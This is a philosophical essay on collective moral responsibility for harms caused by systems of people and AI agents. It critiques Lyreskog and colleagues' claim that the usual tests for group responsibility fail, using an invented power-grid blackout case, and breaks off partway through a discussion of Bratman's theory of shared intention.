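# Collective responsibility for systems of people and AI: why the usual tests fail, and the choice between blaming one person and blaming no one

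## When people and groups can be held responsible

Collective responsibility is the responsibility of a group, as distinct from any single member, for something that has happened or ought to happen. People appeal to it when they blame a company for an oil spill, or say that rich countries must pay for flood defences in poor ones. Philosophers have disputed for over a century whether a group can literally deserve blame, and AI systems that act alongside people now raise a new version of the question. In 2023 David Lyreskog and colleagues argued that the usual tests for collective responsibility (roughly, whether the members know they belong to the group, intend the outcome together and contribute to it) may all fail for systems made up of people and AI. After a catastrophe, we would then have to blame either one person or nobody, and neither seems acceptable.

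### Kinds of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsible". Causal responsibility requires the least. Someone is causally responsible for an event if she was a cause of it, even if she was not the only cause or the main one, and storms can be causally responsible too. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as an engineer's duty to check the pumps. Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make her pay. Moral responsibility means that she must answer for the event. Others may fairly ask why she acted as she did and, if she fell short of the care she owed them, may resent it and blame her.

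A person can cause an outcome without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples. A young child can cause an outcome before developing the capacities that would make blame appropriate. An adult can flip a switch and cause an explosion that she had no reason to expect, and it is doubtful that she is to blame. Legal liability can also differ from blame. An employer may have to compensate the victim of an employee's wrong, so the victim can receive full payment without anyone settling who deserves blame.

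Responsibility can also be either backward-looking, which means deserving praise or blame for what has happened, or forward-looking, which means having a duty to bring about or maintain some state of affairs. For example, the claim that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine is forward-looking and implies nothing about who started the war. Most philosophers who write about groups are concerned with blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), but interest has grown in the forward-looking question of who should repair a harm and prevent it from happening again.

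### The conditions for blaming one person

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for a bad outcome only if she caused it, knew or should have known that her act would bring it about, and could have acted otherwise. Porter and colleagues add that she must have fallen short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. This seems right, since a person can knowingly cause harm for a good enough reason.

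The knowledge condition is harder to define than it looks. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on the wall of a gym. This starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and excuses him only partly or not at all.

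The usual test is whether a person could reasonably have foreseen the harm, not whether he actually did, but writers disagree about how specific the foreseeable harm has to be. Some require that he could have foreseen the kind of event that occurred, such as a broken arm. Others require only that he could have foreseen that somebody might get hurt. The choice matters a great deal for complicated machines, because almost anyone who runs one can foresee that it might one day hurt somebody.

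A sceptical argument, which the encyclopedia traces to Michael Zimmerman, would excuse nearly everyone. On this argument, ignorance is culpable only when it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong at the time. John would then be to blame only if he threw the booklet away fully aware that he should not, and careless people are rarely that self-aware. The argument's premise that the relevant belief must be consciously in mind looks weak. Most of us would blame a babysitter who forgot an infant's allergy and fed her the wrong food, even though he was not thinking of the allergy. That is a good reason to keep "should have known" in the condition.

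In 1969 Harry Frankfurt challenged the requirement that a responsible person could have acted otherwise. He imagined that Jones is considering some action and that Black, who wants him to do it, will interfere with Jones's deliberation if he wavers. Jones goes ahead unprompted, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics ask how Black can know in advance what Jones will do. If some sign guarantees it, Jones's choice was already fixed, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, Jones may have had an alternative after all. Frankfurt later said his main point was that making an action unavoidable is different from bringing it about. The dispute matters less here because both sides can accept ordinary excuses. If a driver's brakes fail and she runs a red light, Frankfurt's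 critics can excuse her because she could not have stopped, and Frankfurt can excuse her because she did not run the light for reasons of her own.

### Three kinds of group

When two people carry a table down a staircase, each intends that they carry it together, each adjusts to the other, and both know all this. This is a joint action, something people do together on a shared intention. A university is a group agent, an organised group with its own goals and way of making decisions. It can raise wages or close a department even though everyone who founded it is dead. The drivers in a traffic jam form a diffuse collective, a set of agents with no shared intention or common organisation whose separate acts add up to one effect.

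Other authors draw the lines slightly differently. Stephanie Collins, in *Precis of Group Duties*, divides groups into collectives, such as a university, which have a group-level procedure for making decisions; coalitions, such as liberals, whose members know that they share a goal and are disposed to work together for it; and combinations, such as humankind, which are everything else. A collective can last only a few minutes and reach decisions just by talking, so the table carriers might become one as soon as they stop on the landing to settle who goes backwards. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, doubts that real groups sort so neatly. She starts from a trail ride on which a friend had a bad fall and the two other riders stopped, and she proposes that when we ask what people ought to do together, we look first at what they know. She is probably right that the categories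 blur into one another, though clear cases of each can still differ in ways that matter for blame.

### Can a group deserve blame that its members do not?

Almost nobody objects to blaming a group when this is shorthand for the combined blame of its members. People disagree about whether the group itself can also be at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces this dispute to a deeper one between individualists and holists. Individualists hold that facts about individual people can in principle explain everything a group does. Holists think that some groups act in ways that do not reduce to the acts and interests of their members.

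H.D. Lewis, writing in 1948, called collective responsibility "barbarous" because he took it to mean blaming people for what others had done. R.S. Downie objected more carefully in 1969 that blame requires a morally faulty decision, and only individuals make moral decisions. On the other side, David Cooper pointed out that we blame clubs and nations all the time, and that a club can survive a complete change of members, so a statement about the club cannot simply be a statement about a fixed list of people. Peter French added that some descriptions, such as "disbanded" or "lost the football game", fit only groups. Deborah Tollefsen thinks we cannot explain away the anger and resentment people direct at organisations as anger at particular members.

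Cooper's and French's observations show that some facts about groups are not facts about any particular members, but they do not show that groups can be blamed. A football team can lose without having done anything wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on collective responsibility notes that Cooper himself conceded that our blaming habits may be misguided. Downie's premise about decisions seems to be the crucial one, yet Collins starts from a very similar premise and reaches a different conclusion. She argues that only an entity able to make decisions can bear a duty, and that collectives can make decisions while coalitions and combinations cannot. Her conclusion concerns duties rather than blame, but the same reasoning suggests that the case for group blame is strongest for a university and weakest for a traffic jam. Theories of corporate agency address whether a company's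 decision is ever really the company's own.

### AI agents and moral agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps without a person approving each one. It is typically a language model with access to tools. When asked to arrange a trip, for example, it searches, compares prices, fills in forms and pays. People and AI agents make up a mixed system when they affect one another's actions.

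"Agent" here means only something that acts towards a goal. A moral agent is a being that can grasp moral reasons, so that others can fairly praise or blame it. Toddlers, for example, are agents but not moral agents. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action".

Most authors deny that present AI systems are moral agents, though for different reasons. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a being must have felt pain to understand what it is to inflict it, and that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything or act for moral reasons. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, bases his argument mainly on commitment. A language model produces text by sampling from a probability distribution learned from data, and he argues that this random sampling is not a choice and that the model does not commit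 to the result as its own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more observable reason, that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable standpoint. Porter and colleagues say that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do.

These grounds are not equally secure. The one that Porter and colleagues offer faces the problem about Jones. If determinism is true, then in a sense people cannot choose otherwise either, so they need an account of choice that people satisfy and machines do not. Véliz also claimed that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That was more obviously true of the software she had in mind than of a language model, whose output often changes when a user supplies a reason. The two sides dispute whether it changes because the model grasps the reason.

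Fewer writers dissent, and they mostly argue about what is possible. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an accommodating camp, which holds that an AI system with complex enough functional organisation could in principle have the capacities for moral agency. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders went further and argued that artificial agents can already count as moral agents, in what they called a "mind-less morality", but they loosened the criteria to do so. Semler keeps the stricter criteria but argues that they don't include consciousness, since intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding could all exist without it. Even so, she says that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness. The majority view, that present AI agents can cause harm and have tasks but cannot deserve blame, is therefore fairly safe, even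 if some of the arguments for it are open to doubt.

### Emergent failures and responsibility gaps

An emergent failure is a harm that arises from the interaction of parts and that nobody would find by examining each part alone. Suppose two shops sell the same medicine and each uses a pricing program. One program matches its rival's price, and the other charges ten per cent more than its rival. Either program behaves sensibly against a rival with a steady price, but together they raise the price by a tenth in every round, so that after twenty-five rounds it is more than ten times what it was. The programs are not candidates for blame. Both shopkeepers helped cause the increase and could have chosen a different rule, but if neither could have known how the other's program worked, the knowledge condition may fail for both.

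A case like this can leave a responsibility gap, which is a shortfall between the responsibility a harm seems to call for and what can fairly be assigned to anyone. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, illustrates the idea with a case that involves no AI. In March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy in its checking and management, yet the courts identified no individual whose fault was serious enough for a penalty in proportion to the harm. So there can be a gap even when several people bear some of the blame. But not every emergent failure leaves a gap. If someone had warned the two shopkeepers about each other's programs, both shopkeepers would be to blame, and perhaps no responsibility would be left unassigned.

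Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which Da Silva finds plausible, is narrower and fits AI agents closely. It says a responsibility gap exists when a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. This excludes floods and landslides, which are not even minimal agents.

Some philosophers deny that there are any responsibility gaps, or that they require a response. Da Silva's definition leaves room for this view because it defines a gap as a shortfall from what robust intuitions require, and intuitions can be mistaken. When a storm destroys a house although everyone took reasonable precautions, the owner may badly want somebody to blame, but all sides agree that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to take the blame. Someone who thinks that a failure among people and AI agents is more like the storm than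 like the ferry will regard it as a misfortune rather than a responsibility gap.

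## The argument that the usual tests fail for systems of people and AI

The argument about people and AI grew out of an earlier one about linked brains. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) discusses technologies that let several people sense, think or decide together in real time. Some of these are brain-to-brain interfaces, in which a computer records activity in one brain and stimulates another. Others need no connection to the brain, such as "swarm" software, in which many people each contribute a judgement and an algorithm combines them. Experimenters have used swarm software to predict sports results and to diagnose pneumonia. *Merging Minds* asks whether people linked in these ways act as a group and, if so, who is responsible for what the group does.

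Lyreskog and colleagues take their tests from philosophical theories of joint action, chiefly those of Michael Bratman and John Searle. As they summarize these theories, a group acts as an agent only if all its members know they are part of it, identify as members, intend to perform the action as that group, and contribute to the action. Two people carrying a table downstairs easily meet these conditions. Lyreskog and colleagues think that people with linked brains could act together without meeting them all, and their main example is an experiment on monkeys.

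### Three monkeys and one arm

*Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which three rhesus monkeys with electrodes in their brains had to move a virtual arm to a target by brain activity alone. The target lay in three-dimensional space, but each monkey saw only a flat projection of it and controlled only two of the three axes. One controlled X and Y, another Y and Z, and the third X and Z, so two monkeys shared each axis, and a computer averaged their signals. The monkeys sat in separate rooms and could not see or hear one another. Over eleven sessions their success rate rose from 20 to 78 per cent.

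Lyreskog and colleagues say that the monkeys seem to have solved the task as a collective, although none of them intended to act together or knew that the others existed. The researchers expect that people could be in the same position. Someone used to a brain interface rarely thinks she is acting together with her computer, and she might not notice other people on the network either.

They describe a direct link between the monkeys' brains, but the original experiment had none. A computer used each monkey's brain signals to work out where that monkey was trying to move the arm, and the monkeys affected one another only through what they saw on their screens. That makes the experiment more relevant to AI than the retelling suggests, since people who work with AI agents also often affect one another only through a machine. The retelling also leaves out that any two of the monkeys could reach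 the target without the third, which would have helped the argument. By the end of training, the group succeeded in about half of all trials with all three contributing, and in roughly another quarter with one monkey doing little or nothing. In those trials the monkeys failed the contribution test as well.

The monkeys' own coordination probably mattered, though a defender of the usual theories could reply that they acted in parallel and the computer did the coordinating. All the monkeys were already highly practised at controlling an arm alone, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the improvement to better coordination among them, not to individual skill. But even if the monkeys did act together, they are not moral agents, and nobody would have blamed them for missing. The experiment can show at most that a group may coordinate without a shared intention, which leaves open whether such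 a group could deserve blame.

The second reason *Merging Minds* gives for doubting the tests is that it may be unclear whose intention led to the act. Suppose an algorithm draws on input from thousands of people and settles on a decision that none of them would say they had made, or even tried to make. It still seems to the authors that the participants, or the network as a whole, made the decision. They add that the program organising the input could range from a simple algorithm to an advanced AI, and that the better it does its job, the harder it will be for anyone to say why the network decided as it did. Lyreskog notes in a blog post about the paper, *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us*, that participants might not know whether they are collaborating with a person or a computer.

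### From linked brains to people and AI

In *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, a workshop paper from the same year, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues applied the tests to people working with AI. They define "hybrid intelligence" as any combination of human and artificial intelligence that serves a more or less definite goal, which includes one person drafting an abstract with a chatbot. They are mainly interested in the larger cases that are also complex systems, where a small change in one part can have large effects on the whole and emergent failures are possible.

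The authors state the problem in one paragraph of a paper of about seven pages, much of which is about their remedy, a "relational" account of responsibility. They begin with nearly the usual conditions for individual responsibility. They then list the three tests that they say most ethical frameworks for collective responsibility require, and claim that systems of people and AI may fail them. Finally, they mention a large system that causes a catastrophe through an emergent property, and say that it would be difficult to choose fairly which individuals to blame.

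Lyreskog and colleagues do not describe the catastrophe, and it is hard to judge the argument without one. The following case is invented.

Three electricity companies each run three AI agents under one human operator. Each agent controls equipment on the same grid and can disconnect that equipment. The companies tested each agent alone, and every agent passed. A blackout follows if at least six of the nine agents disconnect their equipment within the same minute. One evening all nine react to the same signal and disconnect, the power fails, and people die. No operator knew how the agents would behave together.

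The blackout is an emergent failure. When one agent disconnects and the others stay connected, the lights stay on, so a test of a single agent would not have revealed the danger. A company could have tested its own three agents together without producing a blackout, because it takes six disconnections to cause one. No company could have prevented the blackout by keeping its own agents connected that evening, because the other six would still have caused it.

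### The argument in steps

With the gaps filled in, the paragraph's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A group is responsible for an outcome only if all its members know that they belong to it and identify as members, all of them intend to cause the outcome as that group, and all of them contribute to it.
2. A system of people and AI that causes a catastrophe may fail these tests.
3. If the group is not responsible, then either some individual is responsible or no one is.
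4. When the catastrophe results from an emergent property, it is difficult to find an individual whom we can fairly blame.
5. It is also hard to accept that no one is responsible.
6. So after such a catastrophe, the usual theories may leave us with only unacceptable options.

Lyreskog and colleagues never state the third step, but they need it, because they call individual responsibility and no responsibility "the alternatives". They are more cautious about the tests, which they say "may not be met". The grid case looks like an example, because no operator thought of himself as belonging to a group with the operators at the other two companies, let alone with their agents, and no operator intended a blackout. But their claim does not cover every mixed system. Two engineers who agree on a goal and use an AI agent to pursue it might well pass the tests, at least if only the people have to meet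 them.

They are just as cautious about the alternatives, which they say we may find "unsavoury and/or counterintuitive". Neither complaint shows that an alternative is wrong. A grieving parent may be to blame for an accident even if it is unsavoury to blame her, and it may be true, though counterintuitive, that nobody is responsible for a hundred deaths. Ruling these options out requires arguing that it would be unfair to blame any of the operators, or that at least one of them must be responsible.

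The paragraph gives little argument against either blaming one person or blaming no one. The paper says that it will be difficult to pinpoint the individuals to blame, but that could just mean that we lack evidence. If one of twenty guests stole a necklace, the police may never find out which, but there is still a thief. The grid case raises a harder problem, because we could know everything each operator did and still not know whom to blame. The paper's only remark against holding no one responsible is that these systems and their members are "not necessarily amoral". This is true of the grid, since its three operators are moral agents. But the residents of a town hit by a storm are also moral agents, and that doesn't make anyone responsible for the storm.

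The paragraph also makes individuals harder to blame than usual. It says that a person is responsible if she knew what the outcome would entail, but it doesn't mention what she should have known. If actual knowledge is necessary, all three operators have an excuse. On the more common view, people can also be blamed for culpable ignorance, so we would have to ask why none of the operators knew how the agents would behave together before excusing them.

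### From acting together to being responsible

The first step is the most doubtful. *Merging Minds* uses the three tests mainly to judge whether a group acts as an agent, but the workshop paper uses them, in almost the same words, to judge whether a group is responsible. In support, the workshop paper cites *Merging Minds* and three other works, on collective agency, we-intentions and joint commitment. These four works are mostly about what it takes to act together. The workshop paper would need a further argument to show that people can be collectively responsible only for what they do together in that sense.

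The two papers also word the intention test differently. In *Merging Minds* the members have to intend the action, whereas in the workshop paper they have to intend the outcome. Suppose four friends build a bonfire on a windy evening and it spreads to a neighbour's house. They knew they were building it together, they meant to, and they all brought wood, so they pass the tests for joint action. But none of them meant to burn down the house, so by the workshop paper's wording they cannot be collectively responsible for it. Most of us would say they are. If the outcome has to be intended, no group is ever collectively responsible for an accident, whether or not the group uses AI.

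The claim that most frameworks require the tests is also doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the most common way to decide which groups can be responsible is to look for an orderly decision-making procedure, like that of a company or a nation. A board can commit a company to a policy that most of its employees have never heard of, so this approach doesn't depend on what every member intends. Some philosophers also include groups with no such procedure. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that strangers who watch a beating can be responsible as a group for failing to organise themselves and stop it. Raimo Tuomela, whom Lyreskog and colleagues cite in support of the tests, holds that rioters can be collectively responsible even if they do not think of themselves as acting as members of a group. Many philosophers reject such claims about crowds and bystanders, but the case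 of companies alone suggests that "most" is an overstatement.

*Merging Minds* itself grants that people can share responsibility for the combined effects of parallel acts without sharing an intention. It takes this from Blomberg and Hindriks's *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, which imagines two robbers staking out the same bank. One wants the money behind the counter, and the other wants the customers' jewellery and phones. Neither dares to start alone, because the customers might overpower the first and the staff might call the police on the second. Each happens to learn of the other's plan and sees that both robberies would be safer at the same time. They never speak to each other. The first walks in and threatens the staff, and the second follows and threatens the customers.

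The robbers have no common goal, since neither cares whether the other gets away with anything. Yet each knows that he is helping to bring about both robberies, and Blomberg and Hindriks conclude that both men are responsible for both. They think that the robbers would normally be more blameworthy if they had planned it together, though they report that some people they asked did not share this intuition. Either way, the robbers can share responsibility without sharing an intention. This seems right, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the blackout. Each robber understood how his act would combine with the other's, and that understanding makes him responsible for both robberies even without a shared intention. The operators had neither a shared intention nor that kind of understanding.

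A defender of the first step could reply that the robbery is not a case of collective responsibility. Blomberg and Hindriks use the term whenever several people are each responsible for the same outcome, which could instead be called several cases of individual responsibility. In *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, Giubilini and Levy (2018) defend a stricter notion. For them, responsibility is "genuinely collective" only if it is more than the sum of what the members bear and is not just an individual's kind of responsibility scaled up to a company. They argue that only groups engaged in joint action can have it. If Lyreskog and colleagues mean this stricter notion, they have a good reason to use tests for joint action.

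But Giubilini and Levy allow that a group might be responsible in some less demanding sense without meeting their conditions. They also stretch the word "intention" to cover what a group could reasonably foresee, so they would not require the four friends to have meant to burn down the house. And if "collective responsibility" has the strict meaning, then "individual responsibility" has to include cases like the robbery, where several people are each to blame for the same thing. The fourth step then has to show that we cannot fairly blame the three operators together, not only that we cannot single out one of them. The workshop paper's phrase "which individual(s) to blame" allows for blaming several people together, but the paper does not discuss this possibility.

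In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog and colleagues briefly consider a different rule for people whose brains are closely linked. They would be responsible for an effect if they shared an intention to cause it or could foresee it, but not if they could not foresee it or could not foresee becoming part of that particular network. This rule seems more promising than the three tests, and nothing in it is specific to brains. In the grid case, the operators' responsibility would depend on whether they could have foreseen that nine agents might disconnect at once. The case as described does not settle this. An operator who could have learned with a phone call what the other companies' agents would do is in a very different position from one who had no way of finding out.

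## The first test: knowing that one belongs to the group

The first test requires members both to know that they belong to the group and to identify as members. A conscript may meet only the first requirement, knowing that he is in the army but thinking of it as "them". Lyreskog and colleagues do not explain what identifying involves. In an example from Schmid's *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (2016), the physicist Ernst Mach boards a bus and sees a man rudely blocking an elderly person's way. Mach judges that the man is doing something wrong, but doesn't realise that he is looking at his own reflection. Schmid thinks that groups need the plural version of the self-knowledge Mach lacks, so that members know what is happening as something *we* are doing. Similarly, an operator might read about a dangerous cluster of AI agents on the grid and agree that somebody should deal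 with it, without realising that three of the agents are his own.

Theorists want a test like this partly to distinguish joint action from coincidence, since two strangers who happen to walk to the bank side by side can look exactly like two friends walking there together. They also want it for assigning blame. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, points out that when we punish a group, the punishment falls on its members. We need some link between each member and what the group did, or we will punish bystanders who helped to cause the harm through no fault of their own. Sharing a nationality or a sex is not enough. Petersson looks for the link in people's attitudes: members must think of the group as a unit that can do things, and this must help to explain how they behave.

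### Joint commitment

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (2022) gives a more demanding account. Suppose that Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José suddenly stops. Marta is in a position to demand that he keep going and to rebuke him if he doesn't, but it is not obvious that a passer-by is. José also cannot drop out without Marta's agreement. Gilbert explains both facts by saying that the two have a joint commitment, which people make together, which binds them as one, and which none of them can cancel alone. José could cancel a personal decision, by contrast, by changing his mind.

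In the basic case, people form a joint commitment when they openly express their readiness for it and this is common knowledge between them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Joint Commitment* roughly defines something as common knowledge between two people if each truly believes it, each truly believes that the other believes it, and so on. In Gilbert's *Joint Commitment* (2015), Bob asks "Shall we dance?" and Lily answers "Yes! Let's", which is enough to form a joint commitment. If Bob had mumbled the question while the band was playing, and Lily had only been nodding along to the music, they would not have formed one.

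On Gilbert's account, the parties will normally know that they belong to the group, because they can't openly declare themselves ready to join in without knowing that they are joining something. But the account is weaker than the first test in other ways. The parties need not identify with the group in the sense of caring about its goal. Gilbert still counts Marta and José as walking together even if each privately plans to wreck the walk, she by starting a quarrel and he by complaining about his knee.

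Members need not know everything their group does. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility* (2011), Gilbert imagines a group that authorises a leader, Rex, to set its goals and choose members to carry them out. The group may do something horrible even if some members do not know that Rex has set the goal. She thinks the group can be guilty in such a case, but that this does not settle whether any particular member is guilty. The workshop paper cites an earlier work by Gilbert to support its tests, but her account seems to support only the half of the first test that concerns knowledge.

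Gilbert's case for joint commitment relies heavily on what seems natural to say about walking or dancing together. *Intuitions about joint commitment* tested such intuitions in a large sample of people and did not find evidence that commitment is essential to joint action from the participants' own point of view. It concludes that intuitions may be a poor basis for theories of joint action, which is as much a problem for Gilbert's rivals as for her. Philosophers also dispute whether joint action requires common knowledge, which Michael Bratman's account includes too.

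### Who counts as a member

The test applies to all members, so we cannot apply it until we know who they are. Lyreskog and colleagues do not say whether an AI system that is part of the network is also a member of the group.

If AI agents are members and lack awareness, every mixed system fails the test, however well the people in it understand one another. Whether AI agents lack awareness depends on what the word means. A developer can tell an agent in its instructions that it is one of three agents working under a certain operator, and the agent can use that information. This might be enough for awareness in a minimal sense, but a joint commitment takes more. A language model can produce the words "Yes, let's", but if Keshet is right that sampling a reply is not committing to it, the model does not express readiness for anything by producing them. Even an agent that passed the test might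 not deserve blame. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that robots with all the capacities of a moral agent would still lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because of their history.

It seems better to apply this test only to moral agents, which for now means the people. Otherwise, a group could escape blame by adding a member that nobody can blame. Suppose three burglars plan a break-in together and use an AI agent to switch off the alarm. If the agent counts as a member but does not know it is one, the burglars fail the test, so they are not collectively responsible for the burglary. They would have been if they had cut the wires themselves.

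Engineers who together run AI agents from one control room would then pass easily. The three grid operators would fail, because none of them has expressed to the others a readiness to act together. Each may know that other companies use the same grid, but that doesn't make them a group, just as knowing that there are other cars on the road doesn't put a driver in a group with their drivers.

The operators fail the first test because of how their work is organised, and AI has little to do with it. If the three companies had agreed to keep the grid stable together and appointed a coordinator, their situation would resemble the case of Rex. Operators who knew about the agreement might then pass the test, even if the nine agents behaved as before.

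Calling the operators members who fail the test is also odd, because on Gilbert's account people who have never expressed any readiness to join are not members. We can say that the group fails only if we have already identified it in some other way, as Lyreskog and colleagues do by looking at which parts interact. But the people who affect one another are often not the people who see themselves as acting together.

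The argument covers systems in which people affect one another through AI agents without understanding that they are doing anything together. Many of these systems, though not all, will span several organisations. For example, an AI agent might divide a job among twenty freelancers who each think they are working alone. In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog and colleagues imagine a network of a thousand participants in which only a handful receive all the data. The handful might know that they form a group while the other participants do not. The whole network would then fail the test, but the handful might pass it by themselves.

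### Strangers who ought to organise

Virginia Held's argument about strangers who watch a beating is the main challenge to the test. In Schmid's version, a bully attacks someone in a subway car. The bully is stronger than any one passenger, but any two could stop him with a little organisation, and nobody does. The passengers have made no joint commitment and do not think of themselves as a group, but Held still considers them responsible as a group. If she is right, people can be collectively responsible without first knowing that they belong to a group.

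Gilbert could accept part of this. She grants that if two particular people can save someone from drowning only by making a plan together, they may be morally required to make one, but she denies that this requirement gives them a joint commitment. A defender of the test could therefore say that each passenger failed in his own duty to help form a group, and that no group was to blame. Schmid thinks this leaves out the failure to stop the beating, which no passenger could have stopped alone.

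Schmid also thinks Held spreads the blame too widely. She holds that if the collection is responsible, so is every member, though perhaps in different proportions. Schmid imagines a passenger who calls the police and asks the others to help her, but they all avoid her eyes. She has done nothing wrong, yet she is one of the passengers who failed to act together. He concludes that the responsibility belongs to the passengers collectively and does not pass down to each of them. We may not need to go that far. We could blame everyone who looked away for letting the beating continue, and it is hard to say what blame would then be left for the group.

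Even the philosophers who blame the passengers require some awareness. Schmid requires joint attention, meaning that the passengers are aware together of what is happening. Held says that a responsible agent must be aware of the nature of the act. Stanley Bates replied to her in 1971 that strangers who face the same challenge and can talk to one another are not really a random collection. So the passengers must see that they need to form a group, though they do not have to know that they belong to one.

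Larry May and Howard McGary require less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that members of a privileged racial group can have the solidarity that matters for collective responsibility just by benefiting one another as members, even if they do not see themselves as caring about one another's interests. Peter French objects that such groups are not organised enough to be moral agents. The electricity companies did not favour one another in this way, so the view would need extending to cover them.

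For Petersson, blame depends heavily on why people failed to act. He imagines an injured person trapped under a girder that two people could lift together. If the two had no way to communicate, nobody is to blame for the death. If one of them refused even to consider what they could do together, that person is to blame. But if both wanted to lift the girder and the victim died while they argued over whether to pull on "three" or on "ten", Petersson thinks the group itself might be responsible. He also says it would be absurd to blame illiterate shepherds for never organising against a brutal regime when the reason is that they know nothing of how their society works.

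The grid operators are more like the shepherds than the passengers. They could have telephoned one another, but the need to cooperate never occurred to them. On the evening they had less than a minute to act, so any failure to organise happened in the months before, when there was no victim in front of them. Held gives good reason to think the first test is too strict, but her argument applies to the operators only if they should have seen the danger.

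### When ignorance is a fault

Schmid reports two examples from Held. Someone who throws an explosive through the window of a house is responsible for killing the person inside, even if he did not know anyone was home. Someone who rings a doorbell without knowing it is connected to an explosive is not responsible for the resulting deaths. Held says the difference is that we cannot blame people for what was "thoroughly unascertainable". That does not seem quite right, because the visitor could have inspected the wiring. But he had no reason to, whereas someone about to throw an explosive into a house has good reason to find out whether anyone is inside.

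So the bomber's ignorance is culpable and the visitor's is not. Gilbert applies the same idea to groups. On her view, a group can be to blame for a horrible act if it "knew, or should have known" that the act was horrible. To show that the electricity companies should have tested their agents together, we would have to show that they had a reason to, that they could have done so at a reasonable cost, and that the tests would have revealed the danger.

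Lyreskog and colleagues say that we cannot understand a complex system just by observing its parts in isolation. A company that knew this also knew that the grid could be unsafe even if each of the nine agents had passed its test alone. The same feature that is supposed to make blame difficult is therefore a reason to test the agents together. But it is a weak reason, because it applies to almost any machine connected to another, and nobody can test every combination. A specific warning would be a much stronger reason. If four agents had disconnected at the same moment a month earlier and the lights had stayed on, a company that knew about it and did nothing would be like John ignoring the sign above the button.

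Finding the danger might have taken little effort. A full test would require the three companies to build a shared simulation, but comparing their records could have been enough. Suppose each company's records showed that its agents disconnect when they receive the signal that set them off that evening. This might have counted as a pass, since disconnecting can be a sensible way to protect the equipment. But anyone who compared the three sets of records would have counted nine disconnections, when six are enough for a blackout. This assumes that the companies had tried that signal and that the agents behave the same way together as they do alone. If nobody had thought of trying the signal, a joint test might have missed the problem too. The companies might still be at fault for not running one, but that would not explain why they did not foresee the blackout.

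The companies may not be equally at fault. If one of them had proposed comparing records and the other two had ignored its letters, it would be in much the same position as the passenger who asked for help. Perhaps it should then have gone to a regulator, but it would still have a much better excuse than the others. An operator might also have an excuse that his employer lacks, for example if he had no authority to share test results.

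A company can also be at fault for not knowing that its agents were part of a larger system. The first test doesn't cover this, because it depends only on what members know, not on what they should have known. A company could therefore avoid collective responsibility by never asking who else runs AI agents on the grid. We could close this loophole by also counting members who should know that they belong. But companies that should have known they were connected have still not agreed to do anything together. At most, they would be responsible as Held's passengers are, for failing to organise against a danger they should have seen.

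## The second test: intending the outcome together

The second test requires all members to intend to cause the outcome as a group. Companies may know all about one another's agents and still have no such intention. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for several people to share an intention, and some of their theories set conditions that the grid operators could meet more easily than others.

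### Three theories of shared intention

Michael Bratman tries to build shared intentions out of the ordinary intentions and plans of individuals. In a lecture on the theory, Bratman (2014) gives roughly five conditions. Two people share an intention to paint a house together if:

1. Each intends that they paint the house. This is more than intending to paint while expecting the other to paint too, because someone who intends the joint result will normally help if the other gets stuck.
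2. Each intends that they do it by way of the other's intention as well as his own. I fail this condition if I intend that we go to San Francisco and plan to get you there by throwing you in the trunk of my car.
3. Each intends that they respond to each other as they go along, and that their detailed plans fit together. They need not have agreed on a colour yet, but neither can be set on having his own way whatever the other wants.
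4. Each keeps his intention only as long as the other does.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

They can have different reasons. One may hate the old colour and the other the mildew.

The fourth condition helps answer an objection from David Velleman, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*. It seems I can intend only what is up to me to settle, but whether we paint the house is partly up to you. Bratman replies that if each of us will keep the intention as long as the other does, my intention can settle the matter by supporting yours. He also thinks I can intend something that depends on other people if I can predict what they will do, just as I can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if I can predict sunshine.

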